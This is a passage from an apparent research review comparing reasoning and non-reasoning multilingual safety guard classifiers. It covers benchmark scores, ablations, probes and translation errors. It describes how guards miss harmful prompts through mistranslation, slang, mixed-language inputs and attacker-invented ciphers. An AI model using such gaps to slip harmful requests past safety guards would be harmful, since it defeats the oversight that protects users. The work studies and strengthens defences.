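X-Guard can perform poorly even in well-resourced languages. It scores 70% in French, where Llama Guard 3 scores 87%, although it leads in Hindi by 85% to 73%. X-Guard also does better than Llama Guard 3 on prompts that mix languages. In a test of 100 prompts that put a question in one language between two harmless questions in others, X-Guard was right 83% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 62% of the time.

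One of the paper's examples shows how translation can go wrong. A user writes in Maithili about a plan to burn down local government offices and asks how to burn the building. The English version mentions the Gaza Strip, a scheme to relocate a family's district office, and damage to a building's foundations. The classifier labels it unsafe because of the foundations. Upadhayay and Behzadan take this as evidence that the intent survived, but the translation omits the fire, and the verdict depends on a single phrase that happened to suggest harm. The classifier's written assessment is also misleading because it describes a message the user never sent.

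Slang can also cause errors. A translation system that doesn't recognize a street name for a drug will translate it literally, so a request to buy cocaine can become a request to buy snow. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters or switch to English halfway through a sentence, and a language detector may send the wrong text to the translator. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists dialects, mixed languages and languages with complex word forms as the inputs most at risk. According to the survey, translation can also add toxic content as well as hide it.

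Translation also adds delay, but only for users who don't write in English. The translator has to finish translating the whole message into English before the classifier can start, so the wait grows with the length of the message.

### The reply from the reasoning side

Defenders of reasoning can answer that coverage is expensive and never complete. Each new language needs a decent translator and people to check its output, and PolyGuard's developers could check only 50 texts per language. Adding languages to a small model can also leave less capacity for each one. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspect that expanding their translator from about 50 languages to 132 made it worse in every language. Even perfect coverage of today's languages would miss new slang and any cipher or language mixture that an attacker invents. On this view, it is better to teach a guard to work out what is being requested,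 and let it apply that skill to any text its base model can read.

Cost is a strong argument against PolyGuard's approach but a weaker one against CREST's. A developer who can train on 13 languages and lose a point or two on most others doesn't need to train on every language. CREST also scores above 92 on a set of prompts that mix languages. Reasoning doesn't remove the need for language coverage, since MrGuard and ConsistentGuard were both trained on translated prompts.

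Both sides may also blame language for some errors that have other causes. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined 1.9 million chatbot responses from 61 model configurations and found that 22 of them were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Severe mistranslations in the test set accounted for some of the most extreme gaps. The study covers chatbot responses rather than guards, but most multilingual tests of guards also use translated prompts.

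The two camps overlap more than their arguments suggest:

| Guard | Safety training examples | Training languages | Writes a reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 1.91 million | 17 | No |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.19 million | 13 main ones, plus others | No |
| CREST | about 390,000 | 13 | No |
| IndicGuard | about 275,000 | 11 | No |
| MLJailDe | 3,471 | 11 | No |
| X-Guard | about 100,000, plus translation data | English for the classifier, 132 for the translator | Yes |

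X-Guard translates the input before a reasoning guard classifies it. ConsistentGuard does something similar within a single model, whose reasoning trace starts by restating the conversation in English. Bansal and Mishra list the lack of reasoning as a limitation of CREST. In English, guards built for wide language coverage and guards built for reasoning score about the same. Zhu and colleagues measured an average F1 of 79.8 for PolyGuard and 80.8 for GuardReasoner 8B.

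X-Guard's performance suggests that reasoning doesn't make up for poor language coverage. It writes an assessment of every text, but its accuracy falls by 27 points when the text has been through the translator, because reasoning can't recover meaning that was lost before the text reached the classifier.

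## The case for classifiers that do not reason

PolyGuard, CREST and most other guards built to cover many languages don't generate reasoning. Na argues that ordinary moderation is a short labelling task that doesn't need reasoning, and that reasoning guards may score higher because of their base models, size or training data rather than their reasoning. In June 2026, Na published a test that removes the reasoning and keeps everything else the same.

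### The same-base comparison

The test uses GuardReasoner's training data, in which each example has a reasoning trace and labels for WildGuard's three questions (prompt harm, response harm and refusal). Na trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on this data, one to write the trace and then the verdict, and the other to write only the verdict. Na trained both for one epoch with the same settings and repeated each run with three random seeds. The score is the average F1 on the three questions, over the 13 test sets that Liu and colleagues used for GuardReasoner.

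| Base model | Parameters | With traces | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | not applicable | 82.90 |

On Llama, the versions trained with and without reasoning differ by 0.07 points, while the standard deviation between seeds is as high as 0.4, so reasoning made no measurable difference. One pass through the data may be too little to learn to reason well, but more training doesn't appear to help much. The released GuardReasoner 1B, trained with three passes plus DPO, scores 82.05 on Na's tests, only 0.63 points more than one pass of label-only training.

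This result also adds to the doubts about GuardReasoner's own ablation. At the same size, Liu and colleagues reported 74.7 without reasoning traces and 81.0 with them, although their three task scores without traces actually average 72.3. Na got 81.4 without traces from the same base model and nearly the same data. Scoring differences can't explain Na's higher score, since the released GuardReasoner 1B scores about the same in both papers. The label-only baseline in the GuardReasoner paper was probably badly trained, and most of the gain credited to reasoning disappears against a better baseline.

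Adding reasoning traces lowered the performance of T5, an older model with 220 million parameters, by seven points. Na treats this only as supporting evidence, because the drop may come from exposure bias. During training, the model always continues from correct text, but in use it continues from its own output, so an early mistake in a long trace can lead to a wrong verdict. Poor traces from a model this small are weak evidence about the traces larger models would write.

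NVIDIA's study had already made this kind of comparison with an 8B model and found a small gain from reasoning, although Na describes such comparisons as missing from the literature. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) adds a third. Its guard, ARBITER, writes the best case that a prompt is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe, and then weighs the two. The base model writes its own training traces without seeing the label, whereas in GuardReasoner's recipe GPT-4o sees the label when it writes them.

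Islam and colleagues also changed the SFT loss, to stop long traces from swamping the verdict. Their version averages the loss separately within the reasoning, the label, the explanation and the formatting, and then adds up the parts with chosen weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three datasets and tested each model on three test sets. These are the averages of the nine F1 scores for prompts:

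| Training output | Ordinary loss | Reweighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 78.3 | not tested |
| Simple reasoning | 69.7 | 78.9 |
| Both hypotheses (ARBITER) | 73.4 | 79.9 |

With the ordinary loss, simple reasoning did worse than no reasoning on all nine. With the reweighted loss, ARBITER did better than no reasoning on eight of them. Na's result may therefore partly reflect a poor way of training on traces, in which weaker training of the verdict cancels any benefit from the reasoning. But the table has no result for a guard without reasoning trained with the reweighted loss. That guard also had to output formatting and a list of suspicious phrases, so the reweighted loss might have helped it too. ARBITER's reasoning adds at most about a point and a half.

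### A small encoder and noisy labels

The best model in Na's comparison, released as LeanGuard, is a ModernBERT encoder with three small classifiers on top, one for each question. It beats or ties GuardReasoner 1B on nine of the 13 test sets. With a quarter of the training data, it still scores 81.43.

Na claims only that a small classifier is sufficient, since ModernBERT's newer pretraining may explain part of its lead. Na is less cautious in the paper's conclusion, stating that reasoning brings no measurable gain at 3 billion parameters either. The only evidence at that size is GuardReasoner 3B's score of 82.50, slightly below LeanGuard's. Na didn't train a 3B model both with and without reasoning traces.

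Na also tested how well LeanGuard copes with bad training data, by corrupting a random share of the labels:

| Labels corrupted | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | 83.04 | 82.16 | 81.54 | 80.56 |
| T5, labels only | 80.02 | 78.68 | 76.99 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard loses only about 0.8 points for every 10% of labels corrupted. With a tenth of its labels wrong, it still matches a GuardReasoner 1B trained on clean ones. Na takes this as evidence that heavier reasoning guards aren't more robust to noise, but the two models in the noise test, ModernBERT and T5, don't write reasoning traces. The test shows that ModernBERT tolerates wrong labels better than T5 does. A reasoning guard might well do worse than both, since its training traces would justify the wrong labels, but that would need to be tested.

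Random labeling errors are easier to handle because they partly cancel out over many examples. But if the annotators all misread the same slang term, they will make the same labeling error repeatedly, and the guard will learn it.

### Whether the verdict comes before the trace

Na attributes the lack of any gain to the guard's verdict being fixed before it generates any text. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the guard's final verdict matches the one it would give from the input alone. The trace can then correct a wrong initial verdict on at most a share ε of inputs. This bound is trivially true, so the argument depends on how small ε is.

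In one of two tests, Na had the reasoning guard write several new traces for the same input and took a majority vote over their verdicts, which changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), a follow-up on guards that also read images, found that two traces for the same input led to different verdicts in 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases.

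These figures don't measure ε, because resampling compares one trace with another, whereas ε compares the verdict after a trace with the verdict before it. Someone who works out 17 × 24 on paper five times will probably get 408 every time, even if they didn't know the answer beforehand. Also, 5% isn't small here, because competing guards often differ by a point or two of F1. If most of those changes were corrections, they could account for one guard's entire advantage over another.

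Na's second method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations. Na trained the probe on activations at the verdict, then applied it to earlier points in the trace. Its confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. This evidence is more direct because the probe measures the guard's activations before most of the trace exists.

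But a probe can find information that the model isn't using, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out about linear probes in general. A prompt about explosives will produce activations associated with harm whether the guard is about to flag it or classify it as a chemistry lesson. A flat average can also hide rises on some inputs and falls on others.

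Two other papers suggest ways to make the probe test stricter. Na's earliest reading is taken after the reasoning trace has begun, while *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) probes the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates the answer a model will finally give from the answer it is about to mention, since a probe can confuse the two. On a synthetic puzzle with no surface clues to the answer, its probe did no better than chance at the end of the prompt. The paper adds that this doesn't prove the written reasoning was necessary. Moderation prompts are full of surface clues, so a probe can more easily predict the answer early, and its success is weaker evidence that the model has already decided.

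### The argument from information

Na also considers a theoretical argument against reasoning. Call the input X, the correct label Y and the trace R. The guard writes R from X alone, so anyone who already has X learns nothing more about Y from R:

I(Y; R | X) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the bar means "given X".

The equation is correct, but it doesn't show that a trace is useless. The digits of 8,051 determine whether it is prime, so finding its factors (83 × 97) adds no information in this sense, but most people still need to do some calculation before they can answer. The same equation holds for every layer of a neural network, because each layer computes its output from the input, yet guards still need layers. Na accepts this, calling the argument "real but weak", and agrees that a trace could make the decision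 easier to compute.

Besides the measurements above, Na reports that a single linear direction in LeanGuard's internal representation separates harmful from harmless examples with an AUC of 0.926, meaning that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one 92.6% of the time. Na infers that the decision is too simple to need a series of steps. However, training pushes an encoder to make the two classes linearly separable in its final representation, so the result mostly shows that the encoder has already done the difficult computation by that point. This level of separation also leaves many errors that extra steps might fix.

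There is some evidence that extra computation helps even when the model doesn't write out its reasoning. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained a Llama-based guard called CoLaGuard on GuardReasoner's data. It first learns to write reasoning traces, and training then replaces the written steps one by one with hidden ones. In a hidden step, the model blends its internal state with its prediction of the next word and uses the result as its next input. With six hidden steps, the 8B version averages an F1 of 83.78, compared with 83.77 for a guard that writes out its reasoning. The score fell to 82.43 with four hidden steps, 82.31 with two and 80.92 with none.

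That is a drop of nearly three points from removing computation that produces no readable text. Some of the drop may occur because a model trained to answer after six steps has had no practice answering after none. Sai and colleagues also credit training on traces for the 5.37-point lead that CoLaGuard has over Llama Guard 3 even when CoLaGuard uses no hidden steps. Llama Guard 3 had different training data, so Na's objection applies to this comparison.

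Similarly, in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), a hidden-reasoning version of ARBITER beat the original in six of nine settings. If reasoning helps these guards, the benefit doesn't seem to come from writing it down.

### Confidence that climbs during the trace

The best evidence that the verdict is not fixed before the reasoning begins comes from Apple. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) interrupted models after each token of the trace, added the opening of the verdict, and measured the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe". This shows what the verdict would have been if the reasoning had stopped there. In one case, the trace turned a correct verdict on a harmless ToxicChat message into a false alarm, raising the probability of "Unsafe" from 9% to 99%.

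The average probability of "Unsafe" across many false alarms also climbed steadily, including for a Llama 8B model that Chegini and colleagues had fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's data. But these averages cover only false alarms, which are the safe texts that ended up with a high probability of "Unsafe". If 100 safe texts all started at 50%, and half drifted up to 100% and half down to 0%, the average over the half that went up would climb steadily even though reasoning had no overall tendency to raise the probability. The curves are good evidence that the verdict can move during a trace, but not of which way it usually moves.

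For Llama 8B without any guard training, reasoning mostly changed verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe". When it answered directly, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of those and wrongly flagged only 63 new ones. Chegini and colleagues present this as an example of how reasoning raises accuracy, but in their own results this model's overall accuracy fell from 80.0% without reasoning to 77.7% with it. Because accuracy fell even though there were 642 fewer false alarms, the model must have missed more than 642 additional harmful texts when it reasoned.

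The fine-tuned model was more accurate with reasoning (80.6%) than without it (76.9%). This does not directly contradict Na's result, because the two tests made different comparisons. Chegini and colleagues trained their model on data with reasoning traces, then switched reasoning off in use. Na trained a separate model to answer directly, which is the fairer comparison for a developer choosing between the two designs.

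### How both findings could hold

Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the models. The jump from 9% to 99% happened in a general-purpose Llama, whereas Na studied a guard trained on traces written to fit known labels. Such training could easily produce a guard that reaches a verdict first and then generates a justification for it. But this can't be the full explanation, because Apple's fine-tuned model was trained on the same data as that guard and its false alarms rose in the same way.

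The measures also differ. Resampling compares only the final verdicts. If a guard initially gives a verdict a 30% probability and every trace raises it to 99%, the final verdicts will agree even though each trace reversed the initial one. The output of Na's probe might stay nearly constant during these traces if the probe mostly detects that the text mentions something dangerous.

The choice of cases also matters, because false alarms are a minority and large swings on a few hundred texts can disappear in an average over thousands. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that when general reasoning models answered easier questions, the final answer could be read from their activations early on, and the rest of the reasoning added little. On harder tasks, the answer emerged along with the reasoning. A guard probably does the same, fixing its verdict on a plain request for a bomb recipe at once but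 reaching its verdict on an ambiguous story as it reasons.

This would be fairly easy to test with a guard that can answer with or without reasoning, like the one NVIDIA trained on mixed data. Researchers could record the guard's verdict on each input before and after the reasoning trace, then count how many errors the trace fixes and how many it introduces.

### Where reasoning might still help

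Na's same-base comparison covers traces learned through SFT, includes DPO only through the released GuardReasoner models, and doesn't test GRPO. This is a limitation because RSafe, which learned through GRPO alone, did much better with reasoning than without. The guard in Na's follow-up was also trained with reinforcement learning, yet its verdicts barely changed when it wrote new traces. However, that study didn't compare the guard with a version of it that doesn't reason.

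The follow-up also hints at which inputs benefit from reasoning. A 2B single-pass guard beat the 3B reasoning guard on responses, with an F1 of 77.31 against 76.56, but lost on prompts, with 75.91 against 78.71. Most of the gap on prompts came from images. Na suggests that a reasoning trace may be worth having for prompts because they can leave the user's intention unclear, while a harmful response usually makes the harm obvious.

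Model size and test data also limit the result. A model with 1.24 billion parameters may be too small to reason well, and the two comparisons at 8 billion do show small gains. All 13 test sets are standard English benchmarks, and by Liu and colleagues' count only five of them include adversarial prompts. Na reports only an overall average for the Llama pair, so reasoning could help against jailbreaks and the average might barely show it. Na suggests that the benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to help, or that moderation doesn't need reasoning. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the difference matters to an operator who expects determined attackers.

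Na expects reasoning to help when a decision takes several steps, as with rules that depend on one another or policies that require looking something up. The Apple results support this. Chegini and colleagues gave the same models a second task, checking whether an answer agrees with a source document. Reasoning raised the accuracy of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, by 4.4 points on this task but only 0.2 points on safety. On documents that call for calculation or financial analysis, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 80.4% on one test set and from 60.2% to 89.5% on another. NVIDIA's gains on custom policies fit the same pattern.

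Na suggests multilingual moderation as a natural next test, because the line between harmful and harmless prompts may be less simple there. A small guard model might classify an English prompt directly but need an intermediate step for the same prompt in Bengali, such as restating it in English.

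## Does reasoning carry over to languages absent from training?

In English, Na's comparison of guards built on the same base model found no benefit from reasoning, and LeanGuard, which writes no reasoning trace, scored slightly higher still. Languages missing from the training data are a harder test. A guard that has learned to work out what a request is asking for could apply that skill in any language its base model can read, unlike one that has only learned which English phrases look dangerous. MrGuard's very good scores are the main evidence that reasoning carries over, but almost every published comparison changes something else along with the reasoning.

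### Score, gap and agreement

Multilingual tests of guards use three quantities that are easy to confuse. The score is how well the guard does in the unseen language, usually measured as F1 or recall. The gap is how far that score falls below the score in the training languages. Agreement is how often the guard gives the same verdict on the same prompt in two languages.

A small gap in performance between languages can mean that a guard is weak in all of them. When Yang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on RTP-LX, it had an F1 of 45.8 in the five languages MrGuard was trained on and 45.9 in three others.

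Guards with identical scores can also differ in how often their verdicts agree across languages. Suppose two guards each flag 60 of 100 harmful prompts in English and 60 of the same 100 in Swahili. One flags the same 60 both times, so its verdicts always agree. The other flags 20 prompts in both languages and the remaining 80 in only one, so its verdicts agree on 20%. An attacker who tries every prompt in both languages gets 40 past the first guard and 80 past the second. High agreement alone doesn't show that a guard can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, because a guard that flags everything also has perfect agreement.

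### MrGuard in unseen languages

Yang and colleagues compared MrGuard with five earlier guards on five test sets. Each set includes three languages missing from MrGuard's training data, such as French, Hindi and Swahili in RTP-LX. In this table of F1 scores, the first number in each cell is for MrGuard's training languages and the second is for the unseen ones:

| Guard | RTP-LX | Aya | XSafety | WildChat | MultiJail |
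|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 91.0 / 86.9 | 98.2 / 98.1 | 94.6 / 92.1 | 91.5 / 92.7 | 97.4 / 96.2 |
| GuardReasoner | 78.5 / 61.4 | 90.1 / 90.3 | 83.1 / 80.8 | 80.0 / 82.6 | 91.9 / 78.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45.8 / 45.9 | 79.2 / 82.0 | 61.9 / 60.9 | 67.4 / 69.5 | 78.9 / 75.3 |
| WildGuard | 65.4 / 34.3 | 74.6 / 77.0 | 74.4 / 60.6 | 67.9 / 64.8 | 74.8 / 50.8 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 53.5 / 37.2 | 44.0 / 38.9 | 40.9 / 26.1 | 60.4 / 62.5 | 53.0 / 19.1 |
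| DuoGuard | 61.0 / 45.6 | 58.6 / 44.5 | 66.6 / 61.7 | 56.9 / 67.3 | 73.6 / 30.2 |

MrGuard has the highest score in every column, and its largest gap between training and unseen languages is only four points. GuardReasoner, the other reasoning guard, comes second in the unseen languages on all five sets. Averaged over the sets, MrGuard leads GuardReasoner by 9.8 points in the training languages and 14.5 in the unseen ones.

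However, the split between training and unseen languages applies only to MrGuard. GuardReasoner and WildGuard were trained only on English, so four of the five "training" languages on RTP-LX were new to them. The languages also differ in difficulty. On WildChat, a set of real chatbot messages, five of the six guards did better in the unseen languages, so those prompts may be easier.

MultiJail allows a cleaner comparison, because Yang and colleagues also report each guard's score in English. All its prompts count as harmful, so F1 converts to the share that the guard flagged. (The last column is approximate, because it comes from an average over three languages.)

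| Guard | Writes a trace | Flagged in English | Flagged in Swahili, Italian and Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | Yes | 97% | 93% |
| GuardReasoner | Yes | 91% | 64% |
| WildGuard | No | 91% | 34% |
| Aegis 2.0 | No | 77% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 68% | 60% |

The two reasoning guards flag the most prompts in the unseen languages, which fits Yang and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning helps guards generalize. But GuardReasoner's rate falls 27 points from the training languages to the unseen ones, while the rate for Llama Guard 3, which writes no reasoning trace, falls 8.

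Yang and colleagues also measured agreement between English and seven other languages on XSafety. They report that MrGuard's verdicts are more consistent, although they didn't train it for consistency. They give the scores only in a chart. Some of that consistency follows from MrGuard's high recall. All the XSafety prompts in this test are harmful, so agreement can't exceed 100% minus the difference in recall between the two languages. WildGuard flags about 84% of the prompts in English and 44% in the three unseen languages, which limits its agreement to about 60%. MrGuard flags about 86% and 85%, so its agreement must be between 71% and 99%. Llama Guard 3 flags 48% and 44%, so its agreement could be anywhere from 8% to 96%. A measure corrected for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, would show whether MrGuard tends to flag the same prompts in each language or just flags most prompts in all of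 them.

### Other explanations for MrGuard's lead

The Aegis 2.0 guard is the closest match to MrGuard in the comparison. Both start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and train on about 30,000 English examples from the same dataset. In the unseen languages, the Aegis guard flags about 11% of MultiJail prompts and MrGuard flags 93%. MrGuard also has reasoning traces, about 6,000 translated examples and a round of GRPO on further translated prompts, and any of these could explain the gap.

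Translated training examples may well matter most. MLJailDe, which writes no reasoning, missed most translated jailbreaks when trained only on English, but adding translated examples made it accurate even in languages left out of its training. Nobody can rule out the same explanation for MrGuard's results without a version of it trained on labels alone.

GuardReasoner is better evidence for reasoning because it had no translated examples. It flags 64% of MultiJail prompts in the unseen languages, compared with 11% for the Aegis guard, which also uses a Llama 3.1 8B model. However, GuardReasoner trained on about four times as many examples, and most of them came from WildGuard's data, which contains many disguised prompts. WildGuard shares that data but uses a different base model, Mistral 7B, and no two guards in the comparison differ only in reasoning.

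"Unseen" here also means only that the language was missing from the guard's fine-tuning, since the base model had usually been trained on a lot of text in it. The base model seems to matter on MultiJail, where MrGuard averages 91.56 when built on Qwen2.5-3B and 96.50 when built on Llama, although the Qwen version keeps up on three other test sets. Qwen2.5-3B is also the smaller model, so the difference could come from its size or from the languages it was trained on.

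The choice of languages also makes the test easier. The five sets include seven unseen languages in total. French and Italian are close relatives of Spanish, which MrGuard trained on, and Serbian is related to Russian. CREST, which doesn't reason, showed how much training on a related language can help. Only Swahili, of the seven, is a low-resource language, so MrGuard's averages mostly reflect languages its base model probably knew fairly well.

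### Whether reasoning widens the gap

Chen and colleagues, who built ConsistentGuard, say that reasoning can widen the gap between languages. Their ToxicChat scores fit this, but on OpenAI's moderation test, GuardReasoner's score drops slightly less from English to Bengali than Llama Guard 3 8B's does (4.4 points against 5.1). The guards also differ in size and training data.

In contrast, Chen and colleagues' same-base ablation on 100 plainly harmful prompts found that adding reasoning and GRPO, with safety examples only in English, cut the difference between English and Bengali from 41 prompts to 13. The same change slightly reduced the number flagged in French, from 95 to 92, and in Chinese, from 92 to 86. They write that reasoning improves performance in all languages, but on this test it helped where the guard was weak and did not help in languages it already handled well.

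This is the most direct published evidence that reasoning learned in English carries over, although the test can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of GRPO.

A larger comparison comes from Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, a report on a guard from Ant Group that reads text and images. They tested many guards on two multilingual sets, PolyGuardPrompts and RTP-LX, and several scored far lower on the second. The last column of this table is calculated from their accuracy, precision and recall:

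| Guard | Reasoning | F1, PolyGuardPrompts | F1, RTP-LX | Recall, RTP-LX | FPR, RTP-LX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard 8B | Optional | 88.0 | 89.4 | 86% | 19% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason 8B | Yes | 88.2 | 84.7 | 77% | 13% |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Yes | 87.5 | 74.4 | 65% | 32% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | No | 87.8 | 86.4 | 83% | 29% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | No | 84.1 | 52.0 | 35% | 3% |
| WildGuard | No | 76.9 | 55.2 | 39% | 3% |
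| Llama Guard 3 | No | 72.3 | 45.0 | 29% | 4% |

Falls like these can come from how strict a guard is, so they shouldn't be taken as failures to generalize across languages. The two Qwen3Guard rows come from the same model and differ only in whether its "controversial" label counts as unsafe, but one falls by 32 points between the test sets and the other by just over one. Strictness affects the scores this much because RTP-LX contains a lot of mildly toxic text.

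A guard can also score well on RTP-LX by flagging too much. The published figures imply that about 75% of its prompts count as harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 86.0, higher than most guards in the table and almost equal to MrGuard's 86.9 in unseen languages. Yang and colleagues may have used slightly different prompts, but Llama Guard 3 scores about 45 in both papers, so the share of harmful prompts is probably similar. MrGuard's lead on RTP-LX therefore means little without its false positive rate, which Yang and colleagues don't report.

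Whether a classifier reasons doesn't predict its results in this table very well. YuFeng-XGuard, which Bai and colleagues describe as centred on reasoning, balances recall and false alarms well. GuardReasoner-VL, a version of GuardReasoner that also reads images, misses more harmful prompts than strict Qwen3Guard and flags more safe ones.

SingGuard could provide a better test because it can answer with or without a reasoning trace. On text prompts, mostly in English, its average F1 is 87.9 with reasoning and 87.4 without. Bai and colleagues don't report this comparison for the multilingual sets. Their main text results match the scores from the mode without reasoning, so SingGuard's high multilingual scores probably come from that mode too.

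### Changing only the language of a request

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, test how the language of a user's request affects guards for agents. These guards read the request, the record of what the agent has done so far and the action it proposes to take next, then allow or block that action. Their benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, has 1,220 proposed actions, 352 of them unsafe, based on 58 user requests. They translated only the requests, into French, German, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left everything else in the original English.

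A changed verdict could be noise, so the study included controls. A placebo version of each request differs from the original only in its spacing. Six other versions reword the request in English, including one with typing errors and one written by a person. The study also ran the guards hosted by outside providers three times each. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spacing differed. Without the placebo, the same rate of change on translated requests would look like a serious language problem.

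Demirkiran and Ernstberger subtract each guard's placebo rate from its rate of changed verdicts. These are the averages for the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, in percentage points:

| Guards | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Four purpose-built guards | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
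| All nine | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Verdicts change more often in languages with less training data. Among the general models, this trend depends heavily on Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. Without it, the average for the other general models rises only from about 1 point in French to about 2 in Amharic. English rewording had a smaller effect than translation on every guard that showed any change, so different wording alone does not explain the effect of translation.

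The purpose-built guards are the least stable. One of them, TS-Guard, was trained with reinforcement learning, yet it changed 9.3% of its verdicts when the request was in Turkish, compared with 4.5% for the placebo. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't guarantee stable verdicts across languages. However, the documented training data and prompts for these guards are in English, and the study doesn't include versions of them trained without reinforcement learning or without reasoning.

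Translation can change a guard's verdicts without making them worse. ShieldAgent, another purpose-built guard, changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili, the highest rate in any translation. But it blocks 44% of safe actions in English, and translation lowered that rate by 4 to 8 points in every language while barely changing its recall. Nemotron Nano 9B changed fewer verdicts, but its recall fell by 7.4 points in Amharic, from only 54% in English. No guard with 12 billion or more parameters lost a significant amount of recall, but several blocked more safe actions.

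Frontier models' verdicts barely changed across languages. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by at most 1.1 points over its placebo rate in French, German and Turkish, the only languages in which it was tested. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in all five languages. But its verdicts on the original data also stayed the same in all 3,660 paired runs when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request. The rest of the record was enough for it to judge the action, so its stability is no evidence of how well it would judge a standalone Amharic prompt.

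Translating only the request also creates a language mismatch in about 60% of cases, because the agent's record largely repeats the request in English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had expected more changes where the record did not repeat the request, but for TS-Guard and several other guards, they found more where it did. These guards may be reacting to the mismatch more than failing to understand the translation.

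The number of independent examples is also small, because the 589 agent records come from only 58 requests. On one Turkish request for a hotel in Paris, TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of 26 actions to blocking 92%. That request accounts for almost a fifth of TS-Guard's changed verdicts in Turkish. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the records as independent.

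### Separating the causes of a failure

A guard can miss a translated prompt because the guard is weak, the prompt is hard in any language, or the translation is bad. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, a Stanford study of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, separates causes like these, and its method could also work for guards.

The study uses item response theory, which examiners developed to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty from the same set of answers. It models the chance of a safe response like this:

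P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

Here θ is the model's general tendency to respond safely, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is how hard the prompt is in English, γ is how much harder the language is overall, and τ is any extra difficulty specific to this prompt in this language. α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

If α is 1, θ is 1 and β is −1, the chance of a safe response in English is σ(2), or 88%, because the other terms are zero. In another language with a δ of −0.3 and a γ of 0.3, the chance falls to 80%. If the prompt also has a τ of 2, it falls to 35%. A reader who saw only the failure rate would attribute the whole drop to the model or the language, although most of it comes from one prompt.

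The largest τ values in the study belong to a request for help with hot-wiring a car, which was translated into Bengali as a question about how to heat the car. Another prompt, about putting a drug in someone's drink, became a question about secretly drinking it. Native speakers rated 945 translated prompts from MultiJail in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and judged 40 of them poor or unintelligible. Translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ, so bad translations matter mainly for the extreme cases. The speakers also looked at 30 prompts with extreme τ values and perfect translations, and found a cultural mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers.

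Of the 61 model configurations, 22 were most vulnerable in English. The 61 configurations cover only 16 models, most of them tested at several sampling settings. The 22 consist of all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two from Claude. On XSafety, 22 configurations were again most vulnerable in English, though some were different ones. These results are a reason not to assume that English is always the safest language, but they can't be applied directly to guards, whose safety training is often almost entirely in English.

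xAI's Grok models allow a rough comparison of performance with and without reasoning. The configurations without reasoning gave harmful responses to 35.4% of the English prompts and 18.8% of the Bengali ones. With reasoning, the rates were lower in both languages, at 10.0% and 6.8%, and the difference between the languages was smaller. However, these are separate products and may differ in more than reasoning.

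In the study, GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 English prompts as benign or fairly open to a benign reading, based on their wording alone. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Yang and colleagues count every MultiJail prompt as unsafe, so a guard that sensibly passes this one loses points. MrGuard's English score implies that it missed only about 11 of the 315 prompts, so it must have flagged at least 34 of the 45 doubtful ones. Part of its high score may come from flagging prompts that a better test would label safe.

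To apply the model to guards, an evaluation would have to include safe prompts as well as harmful ones, because a strict guard looks more capable than a lenient one when tested only on harmful prompts. It would also have to estimate each guard's strictness separately from its ability to tell safe prompts from harmful ones. Researchers could then check whether reasoning improves that ability in a new language or only makes the guard stricter.

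### An experiment that would settle it

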